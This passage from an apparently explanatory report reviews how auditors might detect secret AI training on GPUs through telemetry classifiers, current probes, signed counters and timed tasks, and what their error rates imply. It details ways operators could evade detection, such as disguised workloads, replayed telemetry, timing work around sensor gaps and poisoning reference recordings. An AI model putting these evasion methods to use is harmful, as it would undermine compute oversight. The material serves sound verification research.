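The researchers cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window. They trained a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and votes on the answer.

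On runs left out of its training data, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows from training workloads, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The paper presents these as results for undisguised workloads, but they cover 1,396 runs, so they must include most of the disguised ones. They also mostly measure accuracy on new runs of familiar programs, because other runs of the same program could be in the training data. When the researchers used only undisguised workloads and left out one workload at a time, accuracy on the omitted workload averaged 97.6%.

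The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. The researchers trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and 99.4% or 99.8% for the B200 (the paper gives both figures). This test is a little easier than it sounds, because most of the data-centre GPUs had a similar model among the other eight. The A100, for example, appears in two versions that differ mainly in memory size. The B200 had no similar model in the data-centre group. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers trained the classifier on one data-centre GPU and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on a consumer card and tested it on a data-centre GPU.

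### What the classifier relies on

Most of the 166 features are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each signal. Some measure repeating patterns using autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a copy of itself shifted by a few seconds. If power dips every five seconds, readings five seconds apart are similar, so the autocorrelation at that shift is high. Other features measure how quickly memory fills at the start of a job and whether power and memory use rise and fall together.

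For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision into two stages. The first classifies the work as AI or not, and relies heavily on absolute levels such as peak memory and power draw. The second separates training from inference using the shape and rhythm of the signals instead of those levels, to keep it from being fitted to how much power a particular model of GPU draws.

Slow rhythms seem to add little to the main result, however. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, whose five readings can't show a ten-second cycle. Most of the accuracy probably comes from the levels of the readings, changes from one second to the next, and features of the job as a whole. Combinations of features matter too, since logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached just 89.8%.

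Reading telemetry once a second also misses much of what happens in a training step. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp measured a GPU's current ten million times a second and found that the optimiser update made training stand out most. If eight H100s share the 7-billion-parameter example, the update reads and writes at most 28 GB on each GPU, which takes about 8 ms. NVML readings a second apart would almost always miss it or average it away. The telemetry classifier must therefore rely on slower signs of training, which may be weaker in a highly optimised run than in a short test program.

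### Five rounds of disguises

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and detector. In each round, they devised new evasion strategies, tested the existing classifier on them, and then retrained it. They ended up with 20 families of strategies. In the last round, the evader had white-box access, meaning knowledge of the classifier's internal workings.

| Round | Type of disguise | Original classifier | Previous round's classifier | Retrained, family included | Retrained, family left out |
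|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing utilisation | 6–96% | Same as original | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use, imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Disguising distributed training | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 100% (rounded) |
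| 5 | White-box attacks | Not tested | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

The percentages are detection rates. The classifier always recognised a disguise after training on examples of it, so the last column is more informative. It averages 95.2% over the 18 families without white-box access and 92.2% over all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this test, but that is the accuracy on mostly familiar workloads.)

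These averages weight every family equally, whether it contains one program or eleven, but an evader would choose the family that is detected least often. Detection was below 90% for five families and lowest, at 42.6%, for a white-box disguise of LoRA fine-tuning. Disguised LoRA was also the hardest case in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, where a classifier that hadn't seen the disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time. LoRA changes relatively few weights, so each update leaves a smaller trace. LoRA matters less for rules on the largest training runs, though Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can also do serious harm.

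Leaving out a family is still an easier test than a completely new idea would be. The four multi-GPU families resemble each other, so when one was left out, the classifier had still trained on three similar ones. The researchers also invented new features in response to rounds 3 and 5, so the disguises in those rounds influenced the classifier even when its training data excluded them. Testing the previous round's classifier avoids this problem. That classifier detected only about half of the training in round 3, and as little as 6% for one attack in round 5.

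Rahman and Tajdari call white-box access a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Such access may be easier to get than that suggests, because operators can read NVML on their own GPUs and train a similar classifier to practise on. The researchers have also released their own classifier and invited others to try to beat it.

On several GPUs, the detection rate for missing families was between 99.6% and 100%. The researchers attribute this partly to traffic between GPUs, and write that the classifier learned to recognise NVLink traffic patterns. But none of the nine signals measures NVLink, so the classifier may have picked up the traffic's effects on power, utilisation or PCIe.

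Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug that measured the whole machine. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt reported by NVML corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the GPU's power readings were about right. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some disguises that kept the CPU busy. An auditor with a meter at the wall could notice the difference even if the GPU's telemetry looked normal.

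### Does training have to use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove the difference in energy use between training and inference. Training takes three times as much computation per token as a forward pass alone, so they conclude that it also uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. In their view, an evader can move the energy use around but can't get rid of it without training less.

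The factor of three holds for energy only if the GPU is equally efficient at both tasks. Here are estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model, with prefill and training at 40% of an H100's full speed and an assumed 300 watts for decode:

| Work | GPU time per token | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.035 ms | 700 W | 0.025 J |
| Training | 0.105 ms | 700 W | 0.074 J |
| Decode for one user | 4.2 ms | 300 W | 1.3 J |

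Training uses three times as much energy per token as prefill, but decode for a single user uses about 17 times as much as training. The gap between decode and training is much smaller when each read of the weights serves many users.

The monitor also measures only power, not how many tokens the GPU has processed. In this example, prefill and training both draw 700 watts, so each uses 21 kilojoules in a 30-second window, although prefill processes three times as many tokens. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study in which inference drew less power than training in Microsoft's data centres. That difference reflects typical use, and an operator who wanted to hide training could run more demanding inference for comparison.

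Their own measurements show how closely inference can resemble training. They examined 286 difficult configurations without training, nearly all of them ordinary inference, on an H100 NVL. In 101 of these (35%), the GPU did about as many operations per byte of memory traffic as in training. Prefill with GPT-2 matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed well below it. Because the researchers picked hard cases, the 35% isn't an estimate for inference in general. The overlap still shows why they needed patterns over time, and why high power alone is weak evidence of training.

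Kimpson found a similar confusion with a current probe when he applied two published classifiers by Gargiulo and Kulp to a small language model on one GPU. The one trained on disguised workloads labelled every window of prefill as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but completely missed one run in which training shared the GPU with inference. Kimpson's own detector raised alarms for runs that calculated updates and then discarded them all. Such a detector responds to the kind of computation, so it can't establish that a model has changed.

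The energy argument is more useful for limiting how much training could have taken place. Training the example model on 2 trillion tokens takes 60,000 H100-hours, which at 700 watts comes to 42 megawatt-hours, and the computation would still need energy however it was scheduled. A data centre that used far less energy probably didn't train the model, but one that used 42 megawatt-hours could have processed 6 trillion tokens of prompts instead. An independent record of the tokens it served would help to tell which it did. The limit would still be loose because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, an operator can change the energy per operation, for example by choosing a different number format.

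### From eight GPUs to a frontier run

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when training uses several data-centre GPUs. Their largest tests used eight GPUs in one server. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the schedule above would need 2,500 times as many GPUs. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips working for months.

Scale could make training easier to detect, because GPUs in a large run have to exchange data at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre whose GPUs alternate between calculating and communicating about once a second. A detector that followed this rhythm at the building's power meter found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. It needed at least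 two readings a second, so telemetry sampled once a second would be too slow. The result also depends on how realistic the simulation is, especially its model of inference, because the researchers chose the power levels for inference.

Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in their telemetry data. This is a serious omission for a classifier meant to watch commercial services, because decode for many users at once looks more like training. The false-positive rate on a busy service could be quite different from 3.06%.

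Reinforcement learning can make training look like inference. A language model generates many answers, and the software uses scores for those answers to update the weights. Generating the answers is itself inference, and it can take up much of the GPUs' time during a run. The study's categories of ordinary training were supervised learning, distributed training and LoRA, so its results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning runs.

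The defender's best argument may be that disguising training requires a lot of extra computation. The four disguises in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and model. At 69%, the same training takes more than three times as many GPU-hours. In the simulated data centre, the most successful disguise made learning less efficient without slowing the GPUs down. Kimpson and colleagues estimated from small training runs that an operator would need 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

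Rahman and Tajdari go further and call such disguises economically "unviable at frontier scale". If a disguise tripled the GPU time needed, the 10²⁶-operation run would take five months on 60,000 H100s, or well over a year on 20,000. That would deter a company racing its competitors, but a government that already owns the GPUs might accept the delay.

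## What can an auditor measure when the operator controls the GPU?

NVML readings reach an auditor through the driver and other software on the host, all of which the operator controls. An operator who wants to hide training can therefore falsify the readings without changing the training.

An operator who invents readings has to make them consistent with each other. For example, a GPU reported as drawing 600 watts should also be reported as warm and busy. Replaying old readings is easier. The operator records the telemetry from a day of genuine inference and reports it again while the GPU trains. These readings have no statistical flaws, since a GPU really produced them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out that no improvement to a classifier would enable it to detect the replay.

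The chip could sign its own readings so that the operator can't alter them. Alternatively, the auditor could measure the GPU from outside, or give it tasks and time the answers.

### Readings signed by the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that would digitally sign measurements of its own activity. The chip would generate a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking signatures, and share only the public one. Anyone with the public key could then detect whether the operator had changed even a single digit of a report, because the signature would no longer match.

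A signature proves only that the chip's security module signed the numbers it received. If the operator can change the numbers on their way to the module, the module will sign false readings. The chip therefore needs a protected path from the counters to the module. It also needs counters that the operator can't reset, which O'Gara and colleagues call secure meters.

An old report's signature stays valid, so signing alone doesn't prevent replay. The usual remedy in cryptography is for the auditor to send a new random number with each request. The chip includes this number in the signed report, which shows that the chip made the report after the request arrived.

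An auditor can also account for the time between requests if the chip keeps a running total of its operations in a monotonic counter, which can only go up and retains its value without power. An H100 at full speed performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If its total rises by 3 × 10¹⁹ in a day, it worked at an average of 35% of full speed, whatever the operator's software reported.

Keeping such a total is difficult because the chip has to update it in memory that loses its contents without power. Flash memory keeps its contents, but it is slow and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the count to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor that supplies enough power for a last copy when the chip switches off. Without the capacitor, an operator who cut the power just before each copy could hide almost an hour of work each time, or up to 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations on an H100. The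 chip could instead add a fixed amount to the count at every restart. Adding a full hour of work would prevent operators from hiding work by cutting the power, but it would also add an hour to an honest operator's count after every crash.

### What today's chips sign

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already sign an attestation report that identifies their firmware and driver. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, each GPU derives the signing key from a secret fused into it and measurements of its firmware.

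An H100 can therefore prove that it is a genuine H100 with approved firmware. The proof doesn't show how many operations the chip performed afterwards, or whether they trained a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attesting workloads on AI chips still needs research and development, and that the technology is better suited to checks on single GPUs than to whole training runs. NVIDIA has since extended the protection to the links between GPUs on the B200, as Asad and Grunseid describe, but the largest runs use thousands of servers.

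An auditor could approve a confidential virtual machine that contains a monitoring program, and the attestation would show that the machine started with this program. The host's operator couldn't alter the program or its readings. But this depends on the CPU's attestation, and TEE.fail demonstrated a way to forge it.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers didn't design existing secure hardware for an owner who is under suspicion and can work on the chip unsupervised. One remedy is an enclosure that erases the chip's keys when someone opens it. For an AI chip, the enclosure would also have to let hundreds of watts of heat escape and be very reliable. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 20,000 GPUs would have more than five a day.

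Even accurate reports cover only the GPUs that send them. An operator could report honestly on one part of a cluster and leave out the rest, so the auditor also needs a reliable list of the cluster's GPUs.

### A probe on the power cable

An auditor can avoid relying on the operator's software by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the supply wires of one H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU on a plug-in card. The coil records fluctuations in the current from 34 Hz upwards. It does not respond to a steady current, so it can't measure the GPU's total energy use.

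The recordings cover 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that processes several batches before each update. They also cover 25 other conditions, such as sorting, copying memory and idling. Ten recordings of each condition gave 930 five-second traces, sampled at 10 MHz.

The software calculates 30 features from each trace. Most describe how the signal's power is distributed across frequencies, and the others describe how its strength rises and falls. None depends on the absolute size of the current. Random forests then classify the trace in the same two stages as in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study.

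On models that were not in its training data, the detector correctly classified 97% of traces as training, inference or other work. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer samples, so the high sampling rate was unnecessary.

The optimiser update, the most recognisable part of training, appears in the traces as a brief drop in current. The researchers made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update, which helped the detector. A real run may update its weights less often than every five seconds, in which case an auditor would need longer recordings. The inference workloads only read prompts, in batches as large as those used for training. This is harder to tell from training than single-user decode would be, but the researchers did not test decode.

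### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested a detector that had seen only ordinary work, and one that had also seen the three other disguises:

| Type of disguise | Trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% |
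| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average detection rate across the models. The interval in the fourth row is 48–88%, so 17 models are too few to estimate the average precisely.

The detector struggles with disguised LoRA because the update takes up only about 1% of the recording, or 50 ms, and hardly changes features calculated over five seconds. The added rule looks for the update directly. It finds the quietest 20 ms of the trace and calculates

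dip = 1 − (average strength in the quietest 20 ms) / (median strength in the whole trace).

If the median is 100 units and the strength falls to 32 during the update, the dip is 0.68, a typical value for this disguise. The rule relabels a trace from inference to training if the dip exceeds a threshold (0.32 for the detector in the right-hand column) and more than half of the signal's power during the dip is below 10 kHz. The second condition excludes pauses, when the signal consists mostly of high-frequency noise.

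The 98–100% figure is weaker evidence than the others in that column because the researchers designed the rule for this particular disguise after seeing the detector fail on it. They also set the threshold so that the rule caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, so that result doesn't show how many it would cause on other recordings.

### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson instead has the operator declare what the GPU will run, and the auditor check whether it runs anything else. The auditor therefore doesn't need examples of forbidden work and doesn't have to anticipate how the operator might disguise it.

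The experiment used the same type of GPU and a similar probe, sampled about 200,000 times a second. The recordings cover 23.4 hours, far more than Gargiulo and Kulp's short recordings. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling with a small language model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson also recorded open training and training hidden in five ways, which either mixed it with inference or changed its timing or power.

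The detector is an isolation forest with 500 trees. Each tree repeatedly splits recordings of declared work at a random value of a random feature until each recording is alone. An unusual recording takes fewer splits to isolate, so the forest averages over the trees and gives more unusual recordings a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold for a suspicious score so that 5% of a separate set of declared recordings were above it.

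The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows for each way of hiding training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, with a new window every second and an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference in the recordings, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, about the shortest possible with this rule.

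There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. No false alarms occurred during those 28 minutes of decode, which is compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

### A bad reference recording

The recordings of declared work are the weak point of this method. If they are incomplete, the monitor may fail in a way any auditor would notice. When Kimpson left prefill and idling out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time.

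Other mistakes produce no warning. Kimpson next left idling out of the recordings that trained the forest, but kept it in the recordings that set the threshold. Idling then got high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.63 to 0.79. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, but it looked as if it was working perfectly because it raised no alarms on declared work.

An operator could cause such a failure deliberately by training while the auditor records the reference. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold, so that training made up just over 5% of them. Because the threshold is set so that the top 5% of scores fall above it, it rose into the range of the training scores. Detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. Adding about four minutes of training to the separate 57 minutes of recordings used to fit the forest made the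 detector miss ordinary full fine-tuning completely.

The auditor can test the monitor by running known training and checking for an alarm. This would have exposed the monitor with the idling mistake, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It wouldn't have exposed the 90 seconds of training, because the monitor in that case still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only the best-hidden run. The test therefore has to resemble the kind of training the auditor is worried about.

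Kimpson concludes that the auditor has to control how the reference is made. Similarly, inspectors who check nuclear warheads against a template first need to know that the template is a real warhead. The reference recordings should also cover several days, because a reference based on four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode from other days as suspicious.

### Which design is better?

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
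|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the GPU training? | Is it doing anything undeclared? |
| Examples needed | Training, inference and other work | Declared work only |
| Main weakness | New disguises and unfamiliar permitted work | A bad reference recording |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work doesn't resemble the declaration |
| Models tested | 17, with 4 to 21 billion parameters | One, with 168 million parameters |

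Kimpson's results look better, but the tests did not include disguised LoRA, the hardest case for Gargiulo and Kulp, or hidden training adapted to evade the detector.

Kimpson also trained a classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's on recordings from the monitored GPU that included the declared work. It too caught all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. A version trained on separate recordings, without the declared work, caught only 0.6% of the best-hidden run. So having recordings of the declared work seems to matter more than the choice between the two designs.

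That favours Kimpson's approach where the permitted work is narrow and stable, such as in a data centre that may only serve a few approved models. A cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like could hardly declare it all in advance, so it would need a detector that recognises training. In Kimpson's tests, undeclared work unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time, so an alarm can be a reason to investigate but isn't evidence of training.

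### Giving the GPU timed tasks

Monfared and colleagues consider an auditor who can trust neither the host nor the GPU's firmware and has no probe. The auditor sends the GPU a task containing a new random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance, then checks the answer and how long it took. If other work is using the GPU, the answer should come late. They tested four kinds of task.

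**Hash puzzles.** A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. The GPU has to find an input whose hash is below a target, which it can only do by trying many inputs. The auditor can check the answer by computing one hash. Solving times vary a lot because finding an input depends on luck. If the average is one second, about 5% of puzzles take more than three seconds even on an otherwise idle GPU. The auditor therefore has to average many solving times. With 300 puzzles, the average is accurate to about 6%, which is enough to easily detect a program that takes half of the GPU, but not one that takes a few percent.

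To compute a **sequential delay function**, the GPU squares a large number, divides by a fixed number, keeps the remainder, and repeats this about a million times. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores can't speed up a single chain of steps. The running time varies much less than it does for hash puzzles. The task uses the CUDA cores, so its running time changes when other programs need them.

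**Matrix multiplications** occupy the tensor cores. The matrices measured 32,768 × 32,768, so each multiplication takes 70 trillion operations, or at least 70 ms on an H100. The auditor can check the result C = AB without repeating the multiplication. It chooses a random list of numbers r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. Five such tests need about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. The GPU repeats the multiplication with new inputs until the result meets a target, so the time it takes also depends on luck.

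An auditor can test whether data is still in the GPU's memory. The auditor fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB with random data. At unpredictable moments, the GPU has to calculate a hash that depends on reading scattered parts of this data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over the much slower PCIe link. In 550 tests, this delayed the answer by more than 350 ms, which an auditor could detect over the internet.

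### What the tasks cost and what they prove

Monfared and colleagues ran each kind of task for ten minutes alongside a language model. The three computing tasks ran continuously and clearly raised the average power draw. The hash puzzles and delay functions also noticeably slowed the language model. An auditor could send tasks less often, but that would leave gaps between them. One matrix multiplication a second would take up at least 7% of an H100's time.

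The memory test barely affected power or speed, because it ran only about once a minute. But it ties up 60 GB that the operator can't use for anything else. That may be acceptable on a GPU that is supposed to be idle, but not on one that serves large models. The test also doesn't cover the other 20 GB, which is enough to run the 7-billion-parameter example.

In the tests, larger language models delayed the answers more. But an auditor can't tell from a late answer what the other program was doing, since training and permitted inference use the same parts of the chip. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and report no error rates. They describe the tasks as indicators of activity, not as proof that the GPU did particular work.

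An auditor also can't easily tell which GPU did a task. Small rounding differences can reveal the model of GPU, but not the individual card. The researchers acknowledge that another GPU of the same model might do the task. This is a serious gap for an auditor because an operator could keep one GPU free to do the tasks meant for another that is training. Sending tasks to all known GPUs at the same moment would make this harder, and a signature from each chip would show which GPU did the task.

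Timed tasks could also support the other methods. If the auditor requested a matrix multiplication at a random moment and a probe's recording showed one at that moment, the recording would be unlikely to be an old one.

### From one GPU to a data centre

Both studies that used a current probe measured a single GPU on a card with its own power cable. Many large training servers use GPU modules that plug into a shared board, so the modules have no separate cables to clamp. A probe on the server's supply would measure eight GPUs, the fans and the processors together, and neither study tested that.

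At Kimpson's sampling rate, one probe produces about 35 GB a day, and probes on 20,000 GPUs would produce almost 700 TB a day. Storage would still be manageable, because the detector needs only 25 numbers per window, and a small computer next to the probe could calculate them.

Access is the bigger obstacle. Someone has to install the probes, make sure nobody moves or bypasses them, and probably stay on site. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the probes would need their own protection against tampering. Under an international agreement, this could mean foreign inspectors working inside a country's most sensitive data centres.

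An auditor would need much less access to measure power where it enters the building. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues described in the previous section, training with the most successful disguise went undetected in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, and it raised false alarms in 0.1% of runs without large-scale training. However, it responds to any load with a rhythm like that of training.

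## How strong is a counter reading as evidence?

When a log seems to show that a GPU trained a model all night, an inspector still has to rule out a faulty sensor, a legitimate job that resembles training, and a falsified log. Even then, the log supports a narrower claim than the inspector probably wants to make.

### Counts that change between identical runs

Most research on the reliability of performance counters concerns CPUs. *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) describes two problems, which *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) summarises. Counts can differ between two runs of the same program, especially for events such as cache accesses, which depend on the state of the chip. The hardware also counts events regardless of which program causes them, so a program's total can include events from other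 programs. Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor, can also inflate the totals. On many CPUs, each interrupt adds to the count of completed instructions.

An engineer looking for the slowest part of a program can tolerate small errors like these, but a security tool often can't, because it relies on small differences between suspicious and harmless programs.

Even accurate counts would have limits as evidence. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) argued in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware* that counters don't reliably capture whether a program is malicious. For example, ransomware and backup software may both encrypt thousands of files. A follow-up, *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), tested 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs and reported a best F1 score of 84.84%. If the errors were evenly split,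 the detector missed 146 malicious programs and flagged 146 harmless ones. Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* that most of the promising results for detecting cache attacks were unlikely to carry over to realistic use.

Other programs also disturb GPU counters, as the ShadowScope recordings showed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists reasons why identical runs can differ too. Which group of threads the GPU runs next depends on which groups are waiting for memory, and that depends on the cache contents, clock speed and temperature. Counts of cache hits or waiting time should therefore vary from run to run. Counts of multiplications should vary much less, because the same kernel multiplies the same matrices regardless of the order in which its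 threads run.

The lesson about malware applies fully. An exact count of multiplications doesn't reveal what they were for.

### What a power reading leaves out

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switches between high and low power in a regular pattern. They found that an A100 reports a new power value every 100 ms, but that each value covers only 25 ms of that interval. In one example, the reported power of the same kernel ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the measurements fell.

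The V100 measures its power for 10 of every 20 ms. The H100 reports an average over one second by default, and measures 25 of every 100 ms if the user requests "instant" power. Yang and colleagues describe this kind of average as a running average of the instant values, so it may also cover only a quarter of the time. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, the measurement window is 20 ms, and the "instant" reading includes the CPU's power.

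The gaps in measurement matter less over long periods. If a job's activity isn't synchronized with the sensor, the measurements catch it at many different points, and the average over an hour should be about right. In the researchers' tests, the energy estimate from a single run of a program was wrong by 39% on average. Repeating the program, adding delays and discarding data from the start reduced the average error to 4.9%.

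Most of the remaining error comes from the sensor itself. Its readings are typically within 5% of the true value, or 35 watts at 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA documented an accuracy of 5 watts. On any one card the error is nearly proportional to the power, so an auditor could calibrate the card once against an external meter and correct its later readings. Without calibration, the readings from two cards doing identical work could differ by 10%.

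An operator might also exploit the gaps by running the GPU for 75 ms and idling it for the 25 ms that the sensor measures. The operator can't choose when the measurements start, but could find the gaps by shifting short bursts of work until they vanish from the readings. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. The GPU would be idle at least a quarter of the time, and a meter on the power cable would reveal the hidden work.

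Readings can be wrong for more ordinary reasons. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s. While a network was training, nvidia-smi's power readings kept switching between high and low. An inspector could mistake the low readings for idle time.

Yang and colleagues tested GPUs only up to the H100's generation, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Slides from DORSAL (2026), a research group in Montreal, describe energy reporting on the RTX 5090 as "not particularly well studied". *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) examined the GB200's clock speed, not its power. Clock readings are momentary samples, and on an H100 running only matrix multiplication they ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz. On the GB200, the resulting error in estimates of how busy the chip was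 averaged out to less than 0.22 percentage points over 50 minutes, even with one reading every 30 seconds.

Data-centre GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats this total as exact enough for its purposes, because the hardware adds it up continuously. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that on the A100 and H100 the total comes from the same sensor, which measures only part of the time. If so, the total has the same gaps, and an auditor should check it against a meter before relying on it.

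### From a flag to a probability

Even with accurate readings, a classifier makes mistakes, and its false alarms matter more when secret training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose an inspector applies it once to each of 100,000 GPUs, 100 of which are secretly training. It would flag 99 of those 100, but also 3,057 of the other 99,900, so only about 3% of the flagged GPUs would be training.

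The paper reports a precision of 97.39%, meaning that almost all flagged windows really were training. Both figures are correct. Training produced 867 of the 1,404 runs in the study, and the published rates imply that it made up about 54% of the test windows. For any other share, Bayes' rule gives

odds after a flag = odds before × (0.989 / 0.0306) ≈ odds before × 32.

| Share of GPUs secretly training | Share of flagged GPUs that are training |
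|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

If one in 1,000 cases is training, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, about a thirtieth of the measured rate, for half of its flags to be correct. An inspector can reduce false positives by raising the classifier's threshold, but will then miss more training.

The absence of a flag is stronger evidence, at least when the operator isn't hiding anything, in which case it divides the odds of training by 88. But the classifier detected only 42.6% of training in the hardest previously unseen disguise. In that case, the absence of a flag lowers the odds by only about 40%.

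Continuous monitoring has a similar problem. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to check, about 190 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

The estimate of 1,100 false alarms an hour is based on a single alarm, and the GPU was idle for most of the test. For decode alone, the test is consistent with up to 6.3 false alarms an hour per GPU, so 10,000 busy GPUs could produce anywhere from almost none to 63,000 an hour.

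Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" under nuclear safeguards. An anomaly leads inspectors to investigate, and the operator may have an innocent explanation.

### When more readings help

An inspector would normally watch a GPU for longer than one window. If errors in different windows were independent, two flags in a row would raise the probability of training from one in 1,000 to 51%, and three would raise it to 97%.

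But errors in neighbouring windows usually aren't independent. If an honest customer spends all day on a job that resembles training, such as reading long prompts in large batches, the classifier may flag every window. The hundredth flag then adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Each of Kimpson's five-second windows also shares four seconds with the next.

Longer monitoring also gives the classifier more chances to be wrong. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, an honest operator's GPU would get an average of 88 false flags a day. If a single flag were enough for an accusation, virtually every operator would be accused.

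GPUs that work together complicate the figures in the same way. A large training run occupies thousands of GPUs at once, so the realistic possibilities may be that a whole block is training or that no GPU in the data centre is. Flags from many GPUs in the same block are much better evidence than a few scattered flags, unless all those GPUs are running the same unusual but legitimate job. A software update could also set off every monitor in the building, though the inspector might need no longer to explain thousands of alarms than one, because they would share a cause.

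An inspector can learn more from the total number of flags than from any single flag. Among 10,000 honest GPUs, the classifier should flag about 306. If 100 of the GPUs are secretly training, it should flag about 402. If errors are independent, chance would almost never produce a difference that large. But a site with a 4% false-positive rate on honest work would get about 400 flags with no secret training. The inspector would therefore have to measure the site's normal rate quite precisely, at a time when nobody was training.

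The calculations can't forecast what inspectors would find, because nobody has measured how common secret training is and the 3.06% reflects the jobs that Rahman and Tajdari chose to run. They do show that a classifier with 98% accuracy can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

### From training to a broken rule

Even if the inspector has ruled out a false alarm and is confident that the GPU was training, the trace doesn't establish which model it trained. Models with the same dimensions produce nearly the same trace, even if one writes poetry and another designs proteins. The inspector can infer even less about the training data, because different data sets of the same kind load the GPU in much the same way. The run may also have discarded its updates, as some of Kimpson's did, and so left the model unchanged.

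Total compute is also hard to establish from one GPU. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former US reporting rule, would occupy about 20,000 H100s for almost five months. To show that an operator crossed such a threshold, an inspector would need readings from thousands of GPUs and evidence that they all worked on the same model. Energy use, as described earlier, gives only a loose upper bound on compute.

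### Running the work again

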